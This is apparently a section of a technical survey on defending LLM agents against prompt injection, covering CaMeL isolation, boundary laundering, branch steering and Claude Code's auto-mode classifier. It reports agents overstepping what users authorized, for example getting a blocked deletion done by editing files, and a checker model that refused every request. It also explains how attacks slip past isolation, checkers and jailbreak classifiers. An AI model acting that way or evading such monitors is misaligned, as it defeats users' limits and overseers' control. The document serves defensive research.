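CaMeL is designed to provide control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines this as keeping an agent's actions within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan runs but cannot add a branch. For example, a plan might send a file to Bob if some untrusted notes describe it as final, and otherwise to Carol for review, using addresses from the user's contacts. Text in the notes can determine which of them receives the file, but it cannot add a third recipient.

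The guarantee holds only if the user's request is trustworthy, which it isn't if the user pastes in a stranger's text. The tool descriptions must be trustworthy too, because the privileged model reads them when it writes the program. The interpreter must work correctly, and untrusted text must have no other route to the privileged model. Protection against wrong values also requires correct policies. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes by the privileged model. For example, if the user knows two people called Bob and the model picks the wrong one, the interpreter will still run the program.

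CaMeL's guarantee follows from its structure, but no formal proof covers the whole system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two ways private information could leak past CaMeL's tracking. One involves code that does not run. Suppose a program sets a variable to "high" and changes it to "low" only if an account balance is below a limit. If the balance is above the limit, the change never happens, so the interpreter does not mark the variable as depending on the balance. But the variable still reveals that the balance is high, and a later step could send it out.

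The other leak comes from retries. CaMeL's original software could rerun a program after a failure, and whether a policy had blocked an attempt could depend on private data. One retry reveals very little, but an attacker who can cause many could reconstruct a secret piece by piece. Both leaks are side channels, which carry information by a route that the designers did not treat as an output.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and used Lean to prove a stronger property called noninterference. For secrets, this means that changing private data cannot change the probabilities of what an outsider observes, apart from whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code a model writes while the agent runs. The language also lets a developer mark an untrusted value as trusted, and they prove in a second theorem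 that this does not weaken the protection of secrets. The proof shows that the software enforces its labels correctly, but someone still has to choose labels and policies that match what the user wants.

### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks that plants malicious instructions in the data that tools return. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues report in the revised version of their paper that CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system.

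Peters-Gill and colleagues, including Shumailov, report newer attack results. They divided each AgentDojo assistant into a coordinator and several specialized agents, then ran 949 attacks on each of five models, with and without CaMeL on every agent.

| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
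| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks that worked on the more vulnerable models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so this test cannot show any benefit from isolating it. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the model, and that participants in a large public competition found successful attacks against every frontier model tested.

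CaMeL reduced task completion more in a separate test without attacks, which used 112 tasks involving industrial equipment. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Other researchers have also found that CaMeL substantially reduces task completion. *SecureClaw*, a 2026 paper on a competing defense, reports a test of CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo, run through an adapter. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30 percent) when there was no attack. The adapter and the choice of model may explain much of the difference from the 77 percent in the original paper. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL was the most effective overall of the ten defenses they tested, but it also caused the largest loss of completed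 tasks on four of five models.

Whether isolation reduces total failures depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a company's tasks encounters an attack, and the average results from Peters-Gill and colleagues apply. Over 10,000 tasks, CaMeL would prevent about 1.3 hijackings and leave about 2,160 more tasks unfinished. The company would benefit only if it considered one hijacking at least as bad as about 1,700 unfinished tasks. That could be a sensible judgment for an agent that can transfer large sums, since an employee can finish a task by hand but may be unable to recover the money. The calculation combines two benchmarks and an invented attack rate, so a company would need to substitute its own figures.

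### Wrong values and steered branches

An attacker who cannot change the plan can still try to change the data it uses. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) studies this in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A privileged model writes a plan without seeing the screen. A quarantined model then looks at the screen and answers questions such as whether a cookie notice is visible and where its button is.

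The plan needs a branch for each situation that might arise. Plans for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while the improved plans for computer use averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches. About half of the steps in these longer plans are alternatives that do not run on a given attempt. These alternatives make the agent more likely to handle unexpected situations, but each extra branch is another decision that misleading data might influence.

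Foerster and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering. An advertisement can imitate a cookie notice. The quarantined model classifies it as a cookie notice, and the agent follows the plan's branch for closing one and clicks on the advertisement. Every action was in the approved plan, so control-flow integrity remains intact.

CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because the meaning of a click depends on what is on the screen, unlike the recipient of an email, which software can check. Foerster and colleagues therefore ran their agents without policies. They tried comparing the screenshot with the web page's code and asking a second model to confirm the answer. Some attacks got past both checks, and making the checks stricter also blocked more legitimate actions. Isolation stopped untrusted text from adding actions, but the system still depended on learned checkers to decide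 whether a planned action was appropriate.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) calls the missing property data-flow integrity, which requires outcomes to stay within what the user authorized even when the agent's actions depend on untrusted data. This property is harder to enforce because the software needs information about which outcomes the user would accept, as well as which actions are in the plan.

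### Policies and false rejects

In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) measured the drawbacks of strict rules about untrusted values. Their system also makes a complete plan before it reads any outside data. It labels every value by how secret and trustworthy it is, then rejects any plan that would send an insufficiently trusted value to a sensitive tool.

Using GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, the system completed 53 percent of AgentDojo tasks with these checks off, and 4 of 949 attacks succeeded. With the checks on, it completed 29 percent, and no attacks succeeded. The checks stopped about 53 percent of all runs before they began, usually because the plan passed outside data to a tool that required trusted input.

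Many legitimate tasks need that. To pay an invoice, an agent has to use the account number on the invoice. If an attacker has changed the number, checking where it came from won't reveal the change, because the real number would have come from the same document. Wan and colleagues proved this limit for monitors that cannot tell safe requests from harmful ones.

More information can help, such as a list of suppliers' account numbers from a trusted source. The company could then allow only payments that match the list, but someone would have to maintain it, and the protection would depend on its accuracy. Garby and colleagues report a similar drawback with CaMeL, which completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks when its policy checks were turned on.

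A system can ask the user about doubtful cases instead of rejecting them, but the user may stop reading the requests carefully. Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's protection depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete. In the meeting-notes example, if the policy allows every address at the user's company, malicious notes could cause the system to send a confidential file to the wrong department.

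### Isolated agents that pass on untrusted text

Several isolated agents do not necessarily form an isolated system. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a system made up of a coordinator, an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends messages, each protected by CaMeL without additional policies. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie, and the researchers hid malicious instructions in the database.

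The database agent and the coordinator treated the database's contents as untrusted data, so the malicious instructions did not affect their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request, including those instructions, as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model then added a step that sent the applicants' information to an outside address.

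Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They prove that it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with an untrusted tool, if the agents can use tool results in the instructions they write. Every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The coordinator can write "send the supplied text to the supplied recipient", but the summary must go through the data channel, where the messaging agent's privileged model cannot read it. None of the 4,745 attacks across the five models succeeded against this version. On the industrial tasks, its completion rate was a further 3.2 percentage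 points below that of CaMeL on each agent.

The current software may still miss some indirect dependencies, because it inherits CaMeL's tracking. The proof also covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes instructions from one other agent. Agents that share a memory or message one another freely would need a different design.

### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) classify tasks by how much the agent must learn from tool results. A task is data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would work whatever the tools return. For example, an agent can send today's calendar to a manager with a fixed sequence of calls, without reading the calendar. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data-dependent, because the user has not specified what those tasks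 are.

Ma and colleagues found that attacks work best when the user leaves the choice of action to outside text. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, 87.5 percent of fixed attacks succeeded on such requests. When the user named the action, 43 to 64 percent succeeded, depending on whether the user also supplied all the details. If the user tells the agent to do whatever a list contains, a malicious entry looks much like a legitimate one. A strict isolation design avoids this risk by blocking new actions from the list, but then the agent cannot do what the user asked.

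Software work often requires the same flexibility. To fix the billing program, a coding agent may need to run the tests, read the error messages and decide which file to open next. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that planning everything beforehand works poorly for such long tasks, because an agent must repeatedly revise its strategy. Passing only short, restricted reports to the privileged model helps, but a report restricted enough to be safe may omit information the model needs.

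Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's task failures in their tests occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. The privileged model also had to be told the exact format of each tool's output, since it had to write code to process results it would never see. An ordinary agent can look at the results and adjust.

Isolation also led to errors that no attacker had caused. Sometimes an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for a nearby machine or period. The controlling program had no step to check for this and continued with the wrong data. A privileged model might have noticed the mistake if it had seen the result, but the isolation that protects it from malicious text also kept the result from it.

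Better planning can recover some of the lost tasks. Foerster and colleagues tested their isolated computer-use system on 109 tasks that an undefended agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. The isolated system completed 28 percent of them on its first attempt, and at least one of five attempts succeeded on 57 percent. In practice, this approach would need a reliable way to choose the successful attempt. Repeating an attempt can also repeat its side effects, such as sending a message twice.

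### Less general agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose accepting this loss of flexibility. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns, including Willison's and the one CaMeL uses.

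| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What malicious input may still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action it chooses, if the user's request is malicious |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads outside data | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
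| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
| Two models | The model with tools handles untrusted values only by name | The values themselves |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before it reads outside data | Values in the program and which planned branch runs |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The action chosen before the request is removed |

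The right pattern depends on the task. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and send them to the accounting department. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file sent to accounting by disguising it as an invoice, but the file cannot make the agent send other private files.

Fixing the plan is less useful if the permitted tools are very powerful. In another example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant commits to using only commands for finding and moving files. Malicious text could still influence which files the assistant finds and where it moves them, which could expose private documents on a public drive. To prevent this, the plan would need to fix the folders as well as the commands, or a sandbox would have to block access to other folders.

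Even when the email assistant takes the correct sequence of actions and writes to the correct recipient, the content of its email may be unsafe. If the quarantined model reads both private messages and malicious text while drafting a reply, it may include private information in the draft. The reply could also contain instructions meant for the recipient's own AI assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having the user confirm each email, but a person may not notice information hidden in it.

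The paper's safest option for a coding agent is to have a quarantined model convert outside documentation into a strict list of functions, with names limited to, say, 30 characters. The coding agent would see this list but none of the explanations or sample code. Willison (2025) questions whether even 30 characters are safe, since a function's name could contain a harmful suggestion. A shorter limit would reduce that risk but make the documentation less useful.

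### Attempts to reduce the cost

Later systems try to isolate less of the agent's work. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides a tool's result only if reading it would restrict what the agent may do next. The agent can therefore read trusted results normally. FIDES can also let the model see a limited answer, such as yes or no, when a policy permits it.

With its policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of policy enforcement when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. With the policies off, hiding and revealing data reduced completed tasks by 6.3 percent compared with the basic agent, and practical attacks became possible again. So most of the protection came from the policies, and hiding data selectively let the agent complete more tasks under them.

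FIDES plans one step at a time, which can take much more computation. When Foerster and colleagues adapted it for computer use, it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while their version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many. The two completed similar numbers of tasks.

When a policy blocks an action, *APPA* (2026) searches a set of approved ways to change the data's permissions, so a task need not end at its first rejection. The choice of approved changes then becomes part of the security policy. SPA tries to make isolation practical over several requests. It saves earlier results with their trust labels, but shows the planning model only a description of each result. The agent can then use an invoice from an earlier request without the invoice's text directly influencing the new plan.

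Weaker isolation can let an agent complete more tasks. SecureClaw lets the model see each result before choosing its next action, as in an ordinary agent loop, and checks the actions separately. In its own comparison, it completed 59 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but a few attacks succeeded. That might be acceptable for a meeting-notes assistant that can only send messages to known colleagues, but a company whose assistant can send confidential files anywhere may prefer stronger isolation, even if more tasks fail.

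## Checker models in deployed products

In several coding products, the agent can read outside text and revise its plan, and a checker model decides whether each action may run. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has such a checker, called auto mode. Anthropic also uses a chain of checkers to keep its models from giving out information about weapons. The company has published error rates for both systems, and outside researchers have tested auto mode.

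### Approval fatigue

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve most commands and file changes. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, puts the figure at 97 percent. The company attributes these high rates to approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests stop reading them closely.

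A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, since most commands are probably harmless. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read some requests much more carefully than others. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission prompts turned off, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands in advance. Without a checker model, then, many users would review commands inattentively or not at all.

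### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions that match the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them later in the project's change history.
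3. Everything else goes to the checker, which Anthropic calls a classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

A few safeguards don't depend on the classifier. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists actions that no mode approves automatically by default, such as recognized deletions of critical folders.

The classifier is a language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, that works in up to two stages. It first answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same text again with instructions to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. The instructions include more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data or disabling security controls, and require the model to consider what the user has authorized.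 For instance, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize the agent to delete a batch of them.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example through a claim that the agent created the files it is about to delete. It removes the tool results so that instructions hidden in a web page or file do not reach the classifier. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent if they look like a prompt injection.

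Anthropic also tried giving the classifier everything, and it did worse on the company's test of overeager actions. When it received only the commands, the classifier made the fewest false accepts but blocked things users had plainly requested.

Hiding tool results also removes evidence the classifier may need. If the agent asks to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or invented it.

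When one agent delegates work to another, the classifier checks the instruction before the second agent receives it, because that agent will treat it as the user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues exploited the same confusion between an agent's instruction and a user's request in their attack on chains of isolated agents. The classifier checks the second agent's actions again when that agent finishes, but it can then only add a warning.

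### What the second stage changes

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False rejects | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False accepts | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data | False accepts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

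Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages reject it, so the second stage can release actions that the first stage flagged but can't block actions that the first stage allowed. Of the flagged actions, the second stage released about 95 percent of the harmless ones and about 11 percent of the overeager ones.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the second stage prevents about 810 false rejects and lets through about one more dangerous action. That is probably worthwhile for most users, but it may not be for an agent that can delete a production database.

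The 17 percent figure is imprecise because it represents only about nine actions. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

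When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops these retries and prompts the user. This limit reduces the risk that repeated attempts will get a dangerous action past the classifier, but doesn't eliminate it. If an agent proposed only dangerous actions, and the classifier had an independent 17 percent chance of missing each one, at least one of the first three would get through 43 percent of the time.

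### People and the classifier on the same commands

For the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester decided. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

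The testers blocked 143 of the commands and the classifier blocked 937. The published counts give the full table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 89.0 percent of the commands and the testers caught 13.6 percent. Adding the classifier to the testers would catch 800 of the 910 commands they missed, but adding the testers to the classifier would catch only 6 of the 116 it missed, bringing the total caught to 89.6 percent.

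The testers caught 14.6 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2 percent of those it missed. If they had caught the missed commands as often as the blocked ones, they would have caught about 16 of them. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognize too. The testers' errors and the classifier's were not independent, even though a person and a language model reach decisions very differently.

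These testers were not protecting their own code, so developers who are might do better. The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17 percent early in the session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change. A reviewer who sees only a few important requests might therefore add more than the 6 commands in the table. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

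The study counted only the dangerous commands that were allowed, so blocking every command would have earned a perfect score. Anthropic did not report how many harmless requests the testers and the classifier rejected in these sessions. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it would still have allowed 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

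### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

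These are shares of the flagged sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline flags six seriously harmful sessions in each. If it flags 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, the shares are 6.3 and 2.4 percent.

Users also choose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so serious harm could be more common in those sessions however good the review is. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and the model that graded them may have made mistakes. A fairer test would assign modes at random and check every session for harm, not only the flagged ones.

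The number of blocks is also a poor measure of harm prevented. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and treats this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But false rejects alone could produce that figure, since at a false-reject rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10 percent chance of at least one block.

### Deliberate attacks

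Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to test auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version removed more failures than it introduced. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught.

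Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09 percent succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of this result. The test gives better evidence about a similar checker in OpenAI's Codex. With full access and no checker, 19 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 5.8 percent with Codex's automatic reviewer.

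Average error rates are a poor guide when an attacker chooses the inputs, because the attacker can keep using whatever gets through. A few weeks after Anthropic published the result of zero in 720, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported an attack that succeeded 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample. Wunderwuzzi concluded that auto mode is no substitute for running an agent in an isolated environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which first announced the feature, also recommended isolated environments.

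### Requests that leave the limits unstated

The commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous. Independent researchers have tested harder cases, where limits the user never stated determine whether a command is acceptable.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 software maintenance tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. Auto mode allowed 81 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. One reason was that the second tier allowed edits to project files without sending them to the classifier, and these edits made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something. When the usual command for deleting something was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. The classifier reviewed the other 160 actions, and it allowed 70 percent of the unauthorized ones and blocked 32 percent of the authorized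 ones.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same tasks in November. Claude Code's checker blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46 percent) and 19 of 52 authorized ones (37 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other two checkers didn't clearly distinguish out-of-scope actions from authorized ones either.

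The requests often lacked the information a checker needed. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only that user's files, but the request did not mention this limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions by the three agents, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

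Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the same checkers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions allowed, original request | Out-of-scope actions allowed, rules stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | Authorized actions blocked, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
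| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for Claude Code's original requests differ from the earlier counts because the checker does not always make the same decision about the same action. On three occasions, it allowed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions. Stating the rules had a much larger effect than this variation and reduced both kinds of error.

The rules helped the agents even more than they helped the checkers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25 to 94 percent. Much of the checkers' apparent failure therefore came from an incomplete request. But these rules were complete and correct because they came from the answer key. A user writing them may forget one, as the user did in the original request.

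Using a stronger model as the checker did not reduce the number of out-of-scope actions allowed in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, the number allowed fell from 10 to 1 when Claude Opus 5.5 replaced the checker, but this was because the new model refused every second-stage request and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false rejects rose from 23 to 134.

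Yang and colleagues also measured how much hiding tool results can weaken a checker. They gave nine models the same checking task with the rules stated. Without tool results, the models allowed 60 percent of out-of-scope job cancellations, because the command contained a job number but not the job's owner. With the results, they allowed 4 percent. Showing tool results to Claude Code's checker might also help, but it would expose the checker to any malicious instructions in them.

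A checker may also identify a violation and still allow it. When the rules were stated, Codex's checker rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and it approved 16 of them. In nearly all of those cases, its explanation described the action as small, limited or reversible. Better information could not prevent this error because the checker already had enough to reject the action.

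### Harm hidden inside a command

A checker that reads only the text of a command can't always tell what the command will do. For example, "make clean" runs instructions stored in a project file, which may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Wan and colleagues proved that monitors with too little information have this limit.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox before a checker model decides whether to approve it. Caper records which files the command changes and whether it reads passwords or tries to connect to the network. The checker reads a short report of these effects. If it approves the command, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

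One test of Caper used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites files. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. In Claude Code with auto mode, 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Replacing the built-in classifier with Caper reduced this to 6.9 percent. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the rate fell from 14.8 to 10.0 percent. The agent and the checker in these tests used models from companies other than Anthropic, so the results apply to auto mode's design and not to the exact product Anthropic sells.

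Another comparison isolated the effect of the report. The table shows one checker model with the same conversation but different information about the command.

| Information about the command's effects | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The model's own prediction | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the checker reduced harm mainly by blocking indiscriminately. Observing the effects reduced both types of error, whereas auto mode's second stage, which receives no new information, reduces false rejects but increases false accepts. The checker still has to be good enough to use the report. With a weaker model, observing the effects cut the share of safe twins blocked from 53.9 to 4.9 percent but did not reduce harm.

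Caper's checker depends on the sandbox because harmful commands run before the checker makes its decision. Anything a command has already sent to the outside world cannot be recalled, so Wu and colleagues turned off network access. A program could also behave well in the sandbox and do its damage later, and their benchmarks did not include attackers who try this.

### A cheap probe in front of a stronger classifier

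Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check conversations instead of actions. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to provide harmful information despite its safeguards. They focus mainly on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what the model may discuss.

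The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's reply. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. But it used 23.7 percent more computing power than the model alone and increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. It could also miss exchanges that look harmful only to a checker that reads the message and the reply together.

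In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first closed this gap with a single classifier that reads the reply in the context of the message, using about 50 percent more computing power than the previous classifiers. To reduce the computing power needed, they then added a first stage that selects which exchanges need this check.

That first stage is a linear probe. For each token it reads or writes, a language model calculates thousands of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and adds the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange appears. Because the model has already calculated the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, it needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate model.

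The system averages the probe's scores over nearby tokens so one unusual word doesn't trigger an alarm. If the average is high enough, a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55 percent and the classifier at 45 percent, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

### Whether the two signals complement each other

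The probe and the classifier were trained on the same kind of examples, so they could have had the same blind spots. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by comparing how different checkers ranked about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about weapons. None of these people's attempts had been used in training. The rankings of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers of different sizes.

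Combining the scores also stopped more attacks. The probe and the Haiku classifier together did substantially better than either alone. They also did better than the pair of text classifiers, which used more compute and was only modestly better than either of its classifiers alone. This fits the theory that adding a different kind of check helps more than adding another of the same kind.

The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to test it, which tends to inflate the result, though equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. A correlation between rankings also does not show how often both checkers miss the same attack. The attacks came from a fixed collection, so the test could not show how the combination would perform against people who adapt to it.

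The second signal can help only when the probe escalates an exchange. If the probe gives a harmful exchange a very low score, the Haiku classifier never reads it. The escalation threshold therefore has to be low, and the second stage has to clear many harmless exchanges.

### Refusals and cost in production

Anthropic ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent, which it would have refused if enforcement had been on.

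The 0.05 percent figure (1 in 2,000 exchanges) is an upper bound on the false-reject rate, because some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful. It does not measure false accepts, which Anthropic could find only by examining exchanges that the system had allowed.

The table compares the final system with the three designs that led to it. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. An answer counted as detailed if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer.

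| Design | Added computing cost, relative to the first design | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and reply | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

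The clearest improvement is in the amount of computation needed. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add only about 1 percent to the computation used by Claude Opus 4. Whether and by how much refusals improved depends on which earlier system is used for comparison. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87 percent from the original system's 0.38 percent. But Anthropic's later version of the original design, in the first row, refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, and the two designs in between refused less than the final one.

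### More than 1,700 hours of attacks

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant a single attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions. An ordinary user is very unlikely to spend that long looking for a vulnerability, but a determined group might.

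Too few vulnerabilities were found to show that the final system is harder to break than the one before it. At the earlier system's discovery rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one is unsurprising. The systems also protected different models, and the rewards and questions changed during the program. The results support only the conclusion that the new design greatly reduced the cost with no obvious loss of protection.

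Whether testers find a universal jailbreak also depends on who the testers are. Nobody in the paid program found one for the earlier two-stage system either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program found some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

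## Reports of sandbox failures in 2026

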